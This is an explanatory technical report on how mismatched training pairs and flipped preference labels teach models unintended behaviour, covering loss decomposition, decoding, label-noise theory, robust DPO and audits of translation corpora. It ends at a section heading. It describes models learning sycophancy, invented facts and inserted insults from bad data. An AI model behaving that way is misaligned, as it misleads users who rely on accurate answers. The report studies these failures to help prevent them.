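# How mismatched training pairs teach models unintended behaviours

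## Mismatched training pairs and what a model learns from them

In supervised learning, a model learns from pairs of an input and a target, the output it should produce for that input. For a translation system, the input might be a German sentence and the target its English translation. For a chat assistant, the input is a user's prompt and the target is a good reply. In a mismatched pair, the target does not fit the input. For example, a web crawler might have put the wrong English page next to the German one, or an annotator might have written a confident answer to a question they had misread. Training does not detect these mistakes and makes every target more probable, so with enough bad pairs the model can learn behaviour that nobody intended, such as repeating the input, inventing details, inserting insults into translations or agreeing with users who are wrong.

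Mismatched pairs are common in data gathered in bulk. Translation researchers use parallel corpora, which pair sentences with their supposed translations, and much of this material comes from automatic web crawls. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, read 200 German–English pairs from one raw crawl, ParaCrawl. They judged 23% acceptable and found that in 41% the two sentences were not translations of each other.

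Khayrallah and Koehn call these "misaligned sentences", and Meng, Wu and Monz (2024), in *How to Learn in a Noisy World?*, use the term "semantic misalignment". In AI safety, "misaligned" describes a model that behaves badly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes models with untruthful, toxic or unhelpful outputs as "not aligned with their users". To avoid confusing the two senses, this report will from here on call a badly paired example a mismatched pair and use "misaligned" only for models. The general machine learning term for wrong targets of any sort is label noise.

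### What the training loss rewards

Language models and modern translation systems produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the input and on the tokens so far. Training lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For an input $x$ and a target $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

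$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the target tokens before position $t$. Training minimises the average of this over all pairs. A target token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. As the probability approaches zero the loss grows without limit.

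In an invented corpus, "Guten Morgen" occurs 100 times, 90 times with the target "Good morning" and 10 times with "Add to basket", a leftover from a shop's website. For simplicity, each target counts as a single unit. A model that assigns 99% probability to "Good morning" and 1% to "Add to basket" is close to correct about the German, and its average loss is 0.47. A model that assigns them 90% and 10% is a less accurate translator, but its loss is 0.33, the lowest possible.

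This holds in general. Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the fraction of the targets for $x$ that are $y$. The average loss on $x$ then splits in two:

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The first term, the entropy of the data, does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. So the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies of targets given inputs, including those of erroneous targets. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) base their criticism of this loss on the same decomposition. A model that gives zero probability to any target in the data incurs an infinite loss, so it cannot disregard the bad ones.

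Real corpora rarely repeat an input 100 times. A network shares its parameters across inputs, so it estimates something closer to how often each target occurs across similar inputs. If nothing in a greeting shows whether it came from the shop's website, the model gives "Add to basket" a 10% probability for every greeting. If the shop's greetings were all in capital letters, the model can learn to produce "Add to basket" for greetings in capitals and translate the rest correctly.

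Trained systems come close to this ideal in some respects. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* that between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs in two standard datasets had targets that mostly copied the source sentence. The probability their English–French model gave to starting such a copy matched the rate in the data. The match was weaker over whole sentences, where the models spread their probability too widely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue from theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, leaves a language model close to calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities agree with the frequencies in its data.

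### From probabilities to outputs

Decoding turns the model's probabilities into text, and the method used affects how much of a learned error appears in the output. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search extends the $k$ most probable partial outputs at each step and returns the one with the best final score, which approximates the most probable complete output. Both are deterministic. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. This gives more varied text, but the review *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) notes that the text can become incoherent when model error makes very unlikely tokens appear too often.

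In practice, most sampling is therefore adjusted. A temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so a low temperature favours the most probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability passes a threshold, typically 0.9 to 0.95. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers of conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search, but it produced many of the translation results on mismatched data.

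In the "Guten Morgen" corpus, greedy decoding always gives "Good morning", even though a tenth of the data is bad. Plain sampling gives "Add to basket" one time in ten, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 gives it about one time in eighty. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 doesn't remove the wrong output, because the correct one has a probability of only 0.90. If the bad share rises from 10% to 51%, greedy decoding gives the wrong output every time.

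Beam search can fail well before that point. A long sentence has many acceptable translations. Suppose a model gives thirty of them a probability of 3% each and gives one wrong output the remaining 10%. The wrong output is then the most probable single output, and beam search will return it if its first few tokens stay in the beam. In an experiment in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), copies made up about 10% of the training data and about 50% of the beam search output.

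Translation researchers usually report such damage in BLEU, which scores the overlap between a machine translation and a human reference from 0 to 100. It counts shared words and short runs of words, and penalises translations that are too short. Ott and colleagues' English–French system scored 41.0, and professional translators preferred its output to the human reference slightly more often than the reverse. Their English–German system scored 24.8, and the translators preferred the human reference 80% of the time. Scores for different languages are only loosely comparable. One wrong word in a thirty-word sentence barely changes the BLEU score, so it is poor at detecting rare but serious errors such as an added insult.

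### Training on responses and on preferences

A chat assistant starts as a pretrained model. The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given responses to given prompts. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but normally applies it only to the response, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them. The same argument about frequencies applies here. If a fifth of the responses to medical questions contain an invented citation, the loss is lowest for a model that invents one about a fifth of the time.

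InstructGPT's developers used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, uses about a million, and other models wrote most of them, so a mismatch today may well be another model's mistake. Lambert says a model can recover from some noise in its SFT data if more training stages follow. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and it presumably depends on whether the later data is any better.

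A model often should not reproduce the frequencies in its training data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Preference training is meant to select what a model asserts from what it knows about. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt $x$. A human or an AI judge has marked one response as chosen ($y_c$) and the other as rejected ($y_r$).

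The older method first trains a reward model, a language model adapted to output a single score $r(x, y)$ for a response. It assumes that a judge picks $y_c$ over $y_r$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

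Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant towards responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model. It trains the assistant on the preference pairs themselves. Each response $y$ gets an implicit reward, which measures how much more probable training has made it:

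$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model, and $\beta$ controls how closely the first must stay to the second. DPO puts these implicit rewards in place of the reward model's scores and averages the resulting loss over all pairs:

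$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r)\big).$$

The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Wrong labels affect both losses much as wrong targets affect cross-entropy. Suppose judges compare the same two responses many times and choose the worse one in a fraction $e$ of cases. For a flexible enough model, either loss is lowest when the better response's reward is higher by $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$. This difference is about 1.4 when 20% of the labels are wrong and zero when 50% are wrong. Above 50%, training favours the worse response.

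A single wrong label can also have a large effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO gives a pair more weight the more the current model's ranking disagrees with the label, which is sensible when the labels are right. But suppose the model already puts the better response ahead by 2 units of implicit reward. A correct label gives that pair a weight of 0.12, while a reversed label gives it 0.88, about seven times as much. Lambert identifies another weakness in DPO. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, so training can lower the probability of both responses, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to outputs outside the training data.

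### Kinds of mismatch

The pairs below are invented.

| Mismatch | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated target | "Der Zug fährt um acht Uhr ab." (The train leaves at eight.) | "All our towels are pure cotton." |
| Target copied from the input | "Der Zug fährt um acht Uhr ab." | "Der Zug fährt um acht Uhr ab." |
| Target with more content than the input | A report that a Leeds bakery has opened a second shop, with no mention of jobs | "Leeds bakery opens second shop, creating 40 jobs" |
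| Answer the model has no basis for | "When did the violinist Tomas Erwell first play in public?" | "On 3 May 1911." |
| Preference label for the worse response | "The Sun goes round the Earth, doesn't it?" | Chosen: "Yes, exactly." Rejected: "No, the Earth goes round the Sun." |

Meng and colleagues found that real mismatched pairs share more meaning than randomly shuffled ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the shared meaning at 3.1 on average for mismatched pairs from ParaCrawl and 1.2 for shuffled pairs. In one real pair, the English sentence gives alcohol poisoning as the biggest cause of death, while the Dutch sentence gives hunting but is otherwise the same. A model learns some correct Dutch from that pair along with the error, and the mismatch is harder to detect automatically than one in a shuffled pair.

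The headline about the bakery may be true, since its writer could have known about the jobs from elsewhere. It is still a bad target, because a model that learns to write such headlines has to supply a number that the report does not contain. The result is hallucination, which is content not supported by the input or, for factual questions, by the truth.

In the violinist example, the target can fit the question and be correct but still not match what the model knows. The same pair can therefore be harmless for a model that saw the fact in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues describe such facts as having no learnable pattern. For example, nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday. They estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

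The label in the last row rewards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Lambert lists sycophancy and favouring long answers among the common biases in preference data. Labelling instructions often don't mention sycophancy, so judges can follow them faithfully and still reward it.

### Random and structured mismatch

The harm these pairs do depends heavily on whether the wrong targets share a pattern. In a random mismatch they don't, so no single wrong output gains much probability, whereas in a structured mismatch they follow a rule or repeat, and the model can learn the rule. Suppose 60% of the targets for some input are wrong. If they are spread evenly over sixty different outputs, each gets 1% and the right answer keeps 40%, so greedy decoding still finds it. If they are all the same output, that output gets 60% and greedy decoding always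 picks it. Label-noise theory gives the conditions under which scattered errors cancel.

Shuffled translations are close to random. Copied targets follow one of the simplest possible rules, and it works on inputs the model has never seen. "Agree with the user" is a similar rule. The bakery and violinist examples are mixed cases. Their job figures and dates differ from pair to pair, so a model can learn little from any one of them, but the habits of adding a figure and answering with a confident date stay constant and can spread to new inputs.

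In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared random and structured errors at equal frequency. He trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 5,000 maths problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in this comparison, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%, measured against every error that could have occurred. When the errors followed one false rule per type of problem, that model gave the correct solution 49%, and none of the models, at any size, favoured it.

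The nine-point preference for correct answers is modest, and the smaller models did not show even that. Scattering had a larger effect. Against only the one wrong solution that the corpus contained, the correct solution held 78%, because the model had spread much of the remaining probability over errors it had never seen. A different false rule is an exception to the contrast with rule-based errors. It corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem and left the correct solution with 56%, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. In models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, he kept the set of possible errors fixed and changed only whether the model could learn from the problem which error would appear. When it could, the correct solution's share fell from 55% to 43%, although it remained more probable than that one error.

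## Label-noise theory: when wrong targets cancel out

Most of the theory about wrong targets comes from classification, in which a model assigns each input one of $K$ fixed labels. A classifier of handwritten digits, for example, chooses among ten labels, only one of which is right for a given image. In that setting, a very large share of the training labels can be wrong before the model's best guess changes. That share is far smaller for text, because there is no short list of possible answers and a sentence may have hundreds of equally good translations.

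### Noise models and their limits

A noise model describes how correct labels turn into wrong ones. Under symmetric noise, each label is wrong with the same probability $e$, and all $K-1$ wrong labels are equally likely. Under class-conditional noise, the probabilities depend on the correct label. For example, annotators might often mark a 7 as a 1 but hardly ever as an 8. Under input-dependent noise, the probabilities also depend on the input, so a smudged 7 is more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, consider it reasonable to expect human annotators to make more errors on harder inputs.

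A model with the lowest possible loss reproduces the frequencies of the labels. Under symmetric noise it therefore gives the correct label a probability of $1-e$ and each wrong label $e/(K-1)$. The correct label stays the most probable when

$$1-e > \frac{e}{K-1}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad e < \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

Up to 90% of the labels can be wrong with ten classes, and up to 99.9% with 1,000. But if all the errors for a class go to one wrong label, the condition becomes $1-e > e$, and the limit is 1/2 however many classes there are. Between these extremes, the correct label only needs to be more frequent than the most common wrong label.

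This derivation assumes that each input has one certain label. When inputs are ambiguous, lopsided errors can do damage at lower rates. Suppose annotators overlook 40% of spam emails but never mark a good email as spam. Of the emails that mention a lottery, 80% are spam, but only 48% get the spam label, so a model trained on these labels will let them through. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives how far class-conditional noise moves the cut-off between two classes. In this example, the best classifier for the noisy labels marks an email as spam only if its true spam probability is above 83%, instead of 50%.

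Menon and colleagues proved that, with two classes, label noise leaves the best classifier unchanged if the chance of a flip depends on the input but not on its correct label, and is below 1/2 for every input. A low average flip rate is not enough, since a dataset with 10% wrong labels overall can have 70% wrong labels on one kind of input. Rates close to 1/2 also make learning less reliable. If the worst flip rate is 40%, a classifier's excess error on the correct labels can be up to five times its excess error on the noisy ones.

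### How neural networks handle wrong labels

These results describe an ideal learner with unlimited data. A real network sees a limited number of examples and can memorise them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by replacing every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. Their networks still reached 100% or nearly 100% accuracy on the training set, but only about 10% on new images, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

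When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the CIFAR-10 labels, errors on new images rose steadily with the share randomised. In theory, an ideal learner could avoid extra errors until nearly all the labels were random. But each training image had only one label, so a network could lower its loss by memorising that label, even where similar images had a different one.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested noise levels much closer to the limit. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled examples and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Some random labels are right by chance, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct and 89% were wrong, just under the limit of 90%. Their best network still classified 91% of new digits correctly.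 On CIFAR-10, with ten randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, a network exceeded 85% accuracy.

One explanation for why models can learn despite wrong labels is that random errors cancel during training. Each example contributes a gradient, the direction in which it would move the model's parameters, and training averages the gradients over a batch of examples. The gradients from random labels point in all directions, so they roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Consistent with this, larger batches made training more robust to label noise in experiments.

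Rolnick and colleagues also tested structured errors by making some wrong labels more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy stayed close to that with random errors until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one, which is the theoretical limit.

The network still needs more clean examples when the noise is heavy. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean examples with ten noisy labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with fifty. This need for clean examples explains part of the contrast with Zhang and colleagues, who lost a correct label each time they added a wrong one. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples did more harm than adding wrong ones.

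The order in which networks learn also matters. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times from different starting points, with one pass over the data each time. On real data, it got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. On random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. From this and other tests they concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and memorise the exceptions later. According to *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024), when some labels are wrong, the correct ones dominate the overall gradient early in training, and the network predicts the true label even for many mislabelled examples. Later it memorises the wrong labels and loses some of that accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled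 Data to Track Memorization* (2022) notes that several other studies found the same order, and that stopping training early might therefore help.

Most of these experiments used artificial errors. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared them with human annotators' errors on the CIFAR images. At the same error rate, networks memorised the human errors more easily, because people tend to mislabel images that are misleading or ambiguous. Early stopping probably offers less protection against these errors. However, *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) cites several theoretical studies of settings where memorised errors barely affect accuracy on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes a continuing debate about why networks that can fit random labels nevertheless do well on real ones.

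### Why text has a much lower limit

A digit has one correct label, but the many correct translations of a sentence share the probability between them, as in the earlier beam search example. Suppose an input has $N$ equally common correct outputs and $M$ equally common wrong ones, and the wrong ones make up a share $e$ of the data. Each correct output then has a probability of $(1-e)/N$ and each wrong one $e/M$. A wrong output becomes the most probable when

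$$\frac{e}{M} > \frac{1-e}{N}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad e > \frac{M}{M+N}.$$

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) derives this condition. With $N=1$, it gives the classification limits of $(K-1)/K$ for $K-1$ equally common wrong labels and 1/2 for a single wrong label. The other rows of this table show how quickly the limit falls as the number of correct outputs grows.

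| Case | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Share of errors at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, errors spread evenly | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Digit, all errors the same | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Simple sentence with ten possible errors | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Longer answer with one repeated error | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Abstract of a scientific paper with ten possible errors | $2^{100}$ | 10 | about $8 \times 10^{-28}$% |

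In the case with 500 correct outputs, suppose that 99% of the targets are correct and that all the valid wordings are equally common. Each valid wording then has a probability of about 0.2%. If the remaining 1% are all the same wrong output, such as a line of website boilerplate, that output is five times as probable as any correct answer. Real wordings are not equally common, which helps somewhat. If the most popular valid wording made up 5% of the targets, a repeated error would need more than 5% to overtake it.

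The harm depends on the decoding method. Sampling would return the boilerplate only 1% of the time. Greedy decoding would usually avoid it too, because it compares single tokens. If the 500 wordings begin with ten different words, each has a probability of roughly 10%, far more than the first word of the boilerplate. A search for the most probable complete output, which beam search approximates, would return the boilerplate every time.

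Scattered errors have the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A perfectly trained model would misspell about ten words in each story it sampled, and only about one story in 38,000 would have no mistakes. Yet the most probable story would have none, because the correct spelling is the most likely one for every word.

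They also searched for the most probable outputs of real models. For a Chinese–English translation system, the most probable output was empty for 58% of the input sentences. For the base version of LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, it was empty for 71% of 1,000 prompts, even though the model gave an empty output a probability of only about one in 10,000. Most of the prompts for which it was not empty asked for a fact with a single answer. The rate fell to 16% and 8% in two versions of the model that were trained further on full responses.

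A model can also give empty outputs too much probability when its training data contains no empty targets. Yoshida and colleagues think this happened in a story-writing model that they trained on clean data. Whatever the cause, the empty output can be more probable than any single good one. When they searched only among translations of a fixed length, the most probable ones were nearly always fluent and relevant, so the model could produce good translations but gave each one less probability than the empty output. Yoshida's thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), describes the problem as a tiny amount of bad data leading to a sizeable amount of bad output.

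### Correcting the loss

If developers know how often labels flip, they can change the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Natarajan and colleagues gave a formula for two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. Let $\rho_{+1}$ be the probability that a label of $+1$ flips, and $\rho_{-1}$ the same for $-1$. If $\ell(t,y)$ is the usual loss for a prediction $t$ and an observed label $y$, the corrected loss is

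$$\tilde\ell(t,y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y) - \rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_{+1}-\rho_{-1}}.$$

The second term subtracts part of the loss that the opposite label would have given. To see why this works, suppose both flip rates equal $e$ and the true label is $y$. The training data shows $y$ with probability $1-e$ and $-y$ with probability $e$, so the average corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)\,\ell(t,y) - e\,\ell(t,-y)\big] + e\big[(1-e)\,\ell(t,-y) - e\,\ell(t,y)\big]}{1-2e}.$$

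The terms with $\ell(t,-y)$ cancel, leaving $\ell(t,y)$ multiplied by $\frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e}$. This factor equals 1 because $(1-e)^2 - e^2 = 1-2e$, so the average is the loss on the true label.

With a flip rate of 20%, a model that gives the true label a probability of 0.9 should have a loss of 0.11. The corrected loss is −0.63 when the observed label is right and 3.03 when it is wrong, which averages to 0.11 when 20% of labels are wrong. The corrected loss varies much more between examples than the original loss, so training needs more data, especially when the two flip rates add up to nearly 1 and the denominator is close to zero. On an artificial dataset, the methods in the paper were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted.

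Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the correction to any number of classes. They collect the flip rates in a transition matrix $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an input of class $i$ carries the label $j$. One version of their method, backward correction, multiplies the losses for all possible labels by the inverse of $T$, which generalises the formula above. The other, forward correction, applies the noise to the model's predictions and compares the result with the observed label $i$:

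$$\ell^{\rightarrow} = -\log \sum_{j} T_{ji}\, p_\theta(j \mid x).$$

The model can then predict the true classes, while the matrix accounts for the errors in the labels. Forward correction usually worked better in the experiments. In the hardest test, 60% of the labels in the affected classes changed to one other class, such as from truck to automobile. This is above the limit of 1/2. The figures below are percentages of test images that the networks classified correctly.

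| Dataset | No added errors | Errors, no correction | Forward correction, true matrix | Forward correction, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 53.6 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5 | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

With the true matrix, the correction removed nearly all the damage, but in practice developers have to estimate the matrix. Patrini and colleagues first trained a network on the noisy labels and found the image it most confidently assigned to each class. They assumed that this image truly belonged to the class and used the network's probabilities for it as estimates of the flip rates. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this method failed completely, possibly because there were too few images per class. A more basic difficulty is that, above the limit, developers can't determine the flip rates without outside information. If 60% of cats are labelled "dog" and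 60% of dogs are labelled "cat", the data looks the same as it would if 40% of each were mislabelled and the two names were swapped.

Their test on real errors used a million clothing photographs with noisy labels. Forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%, while training on 50,000 clean examples gave 75.2%. Training with forward correction first and then on the clean examples gave 80.4%. A single matrix cannot describe errors that depend on the individual photograph, which may be why the correction helped so little. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) covers later methods that use clean examples to estimate the matrix or let it vary with the input. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need to know the error rates the bottleneck for most such corrections, and proposes a loss that doesn't require them.

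A full transition matrix is infeasible for generated text because it would need a row for every possible output. Even for single tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 would require 2.5 billion entries. Methods such as loss truncation instead drop high-loss targets. But a preference label has only two possible values, so the two-class correction applies to it directly.

### Flipped preference labels

In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied the correction to direct preference optimization. Natarajan had also worked on the original formula. They assume that each preference label is reversed with the same probability $\varepsilon$, below 1/2. If $\mathcal{L}(y_c, y_r)$ is the DPO loss for a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the robust loss is

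$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c, y_r) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_r, y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This is the formula of Natarajan and colleagues with both flip rates equal to $\varepsilon$. Its average over random flips again equals the loss on the true labels.

In the earlier example of a model that already ranks the two responses correctly, DPO gave a correct label a weight of 0.12 and a reversed one 0.88. If 20% of the labels are reversed, the average push towards the better response is $0.8 \times 0.12 - 0.2 \times 0.88 = -0.08$, so training moves the model back towards the worse one. Robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, here 0.33, to both weights, which raises the average push to $0.8 \times 0.45 - 0.2 \times 1.21 = 0.12$, the same as with clean labels. Each reversed label now pushes harder in the wrong direction, but the correct labels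 gain more in total because there are more of them.

Robust DPO also needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis of a simplified class of models implies that it needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels. That is about three times as many when the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is 20% and 25 times as many when it is 40%.

The first test of robust DPO used film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small language model by current standards, had to continue reviews in a positive tone, and a separate sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences. With 40% of the 10,000 training labels reversed at random, plain DPO reached an average score of 0.88 out of 1. Robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as plain DPO trained on clean labels. Conservative DPO, a common alternative that treats every label as slightly uncertain, reached 0.83.

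The second test used human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness collected by the AI company Anthropic. The true error rate in this data is unknown. With Llama-2-7B as the model and GPT-4 as the judge, DPO improved the win rate by 45.8% over the starting model, and robust DPO improved it by 51.2%. This gain is smaller and less certain. Chowdhury and colleagues chose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ because it gave the best accuracy on part of the test set, an advantage that plain DPO did not have.

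*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduces another variant, Dr. DPO, which adds a parameter that changes how much each pair counts in training. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces DPO-PRO, which models uncertainty about the preferences themselves, and reports that it handles noisy preferences better than existing DPO variants.

### Disagreement and shared bias

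People's preference labels are often inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, compared scores that the same person gave for similar prompts and counted two scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, the typical annotator gave conflicting scores in more than half of these comparisons. The figure was about a third in another dataset, PluriHarms. Some of these conflicts may be reasonable, since similar prompts can call for different answers. These figures measure how often people contradict themselves, not how often they disagree with each other.

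Neither kind of disagreement gives the flip rate $\varepsilon$ directly. If two raters each make independent random mistakes on 20% of pairs, they will disagree on 32% of pairs. But *Hidden Consensus* (2026) emphasises that people also disagree because a question is ambiguous or their values differ. If 80% of people prefer a short answer and 20% a detailed one, nobody has made a mistake. A developer who sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 in this case will train the model as if everyone preferred the short answer.

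Mistakes that raters share, such as the biases towards long answers and agreement with the user, are a more serious problem for the correction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another example, in which raters prefer a fluent but wrong answer. These errors depend on the input, and their rate can exceed the limit of 1/2 for some kinds of pairs even when the average rate is low.

Robust DPO can then make the model worse. Suppose raters make random mistakes on 10% of most pairs. In a fifth of the pairs, however, the worse response is longer, and raters choose it 70% of the time. The overall error rate is 22%, so a developer who measured it accurately would set $\varepsilon$ to 0.22. If a fraction $q$ of the labels favour the better response, and $q$ lies between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, the robust loss is lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring that response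 is

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

For pairs in which the longer response is worse, $q$ is 0.30, so plain DPO would give the better response a probability of 30%, while robust DPO would give it only 14%. The correction treats the minority of correct labels as random mistakes and removes most of their influence.

Finding errors that come from a bias the raters share takes information from outside the group. More labels from the same raters would not reveal these errors, because people with the same bias tend to agree. A test set they had labelled would not reveal them either, because a model with the same bias would score well on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests fact-checking and expert labels for answers that are fluent but wrong, and evaluations that control for length where raters favour longer answers.

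## Copied, shuffled and repeated sentences in translation data

Translation researchers have measured how mismatched pairs affect models by adding known errors to clean parallel corpora. The kind of error mattered much more than its frequency. In one German–English experiment, adding as many shuffled pairs as there were clean ones lowered a neural system's score by 1.9 BLEU, while adding untranslated sentences equal to only 5% of the clean pairs lowered it by 9.6. In later experiments, other patterns of error made a system loop or reproduce unrelated training sentences while its BLEU score hardly changed.

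### What web-crawled corpora contain

The artificial errors imitate real ones. Khayrallah and Koehn sorted their 200 pairs from the raw ParaCrawl corpus as follows.

| Kind of pair | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | 23% |
| Not translations of each other | 41% |
| Both sentences English | 10% |
| Both sentences German | 10% |
| Untranslated (source and target identical) | 4% |
| A third language on one or both sides | 3% |
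| Very short segments (up to five tokens) | 6% |
| Markup, code or random characters | 2% |

They judged leniently, accepting pairs that consisted mostly of names, dates or page navigation. Because the sample was so small, the 41% could be off by about seven points in either direction, and the 4% represents only eight pairs.

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger audit. Fifty-one volunteers judged up to 100 random lines from each of 205 corpora, 106 of them parallel corpora from three large public releases. For each release, the table gives one average that counts every language equally and another that gives more weight to languages with more data.

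| Release | Correct, languages equal | Not translations, languages equal | Correct, weighted by size | Not translations, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29% | 29% | 54% | 32% |
| ParaCrawl v7.1 | 76% | 19% | 83% | 15% |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 68% | 51% | 47% |

Most of the remaining pairs were in the wrong language or contained no real language. In 15 of the 205 corpora, the volunteers found no correct sentences. These are rough estimates, because the audit concentrated on languages with little data and many volunteers did not speak the languages they judged. On a subset of CCAligned, non-speakers agreed with speakers 79% of the time about whether a pair was correct.

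Many of the bad pairs in WikiMatrix, which comes from Wikipedia, had the same structure but different facts. In one, the English sentence names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, while the Dutch names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Kreutzer and colleagues warn that such pairs may encourage a model to invent facts. They also found whole corpora of copies in JW300, a collection crawled from a religious website. Of its 417 corpora, 48 were labelled as sign languages but contained ordinary text, mostly in English or Spanish. The "Zambian sign language" side of one corpus was a copy of the English side.

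Kreutzer and colleagues compared their results with the scores of a translation model trained on similar data. Across 21 languages, translation quality had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct pairs, 0.66 with the amount of data, and 0.73 with the estimated number of correct pairs. These correlations cannot separate the effects of different kinds of error, which requires a controlled experiment.

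### Adding errors to a clean corpus

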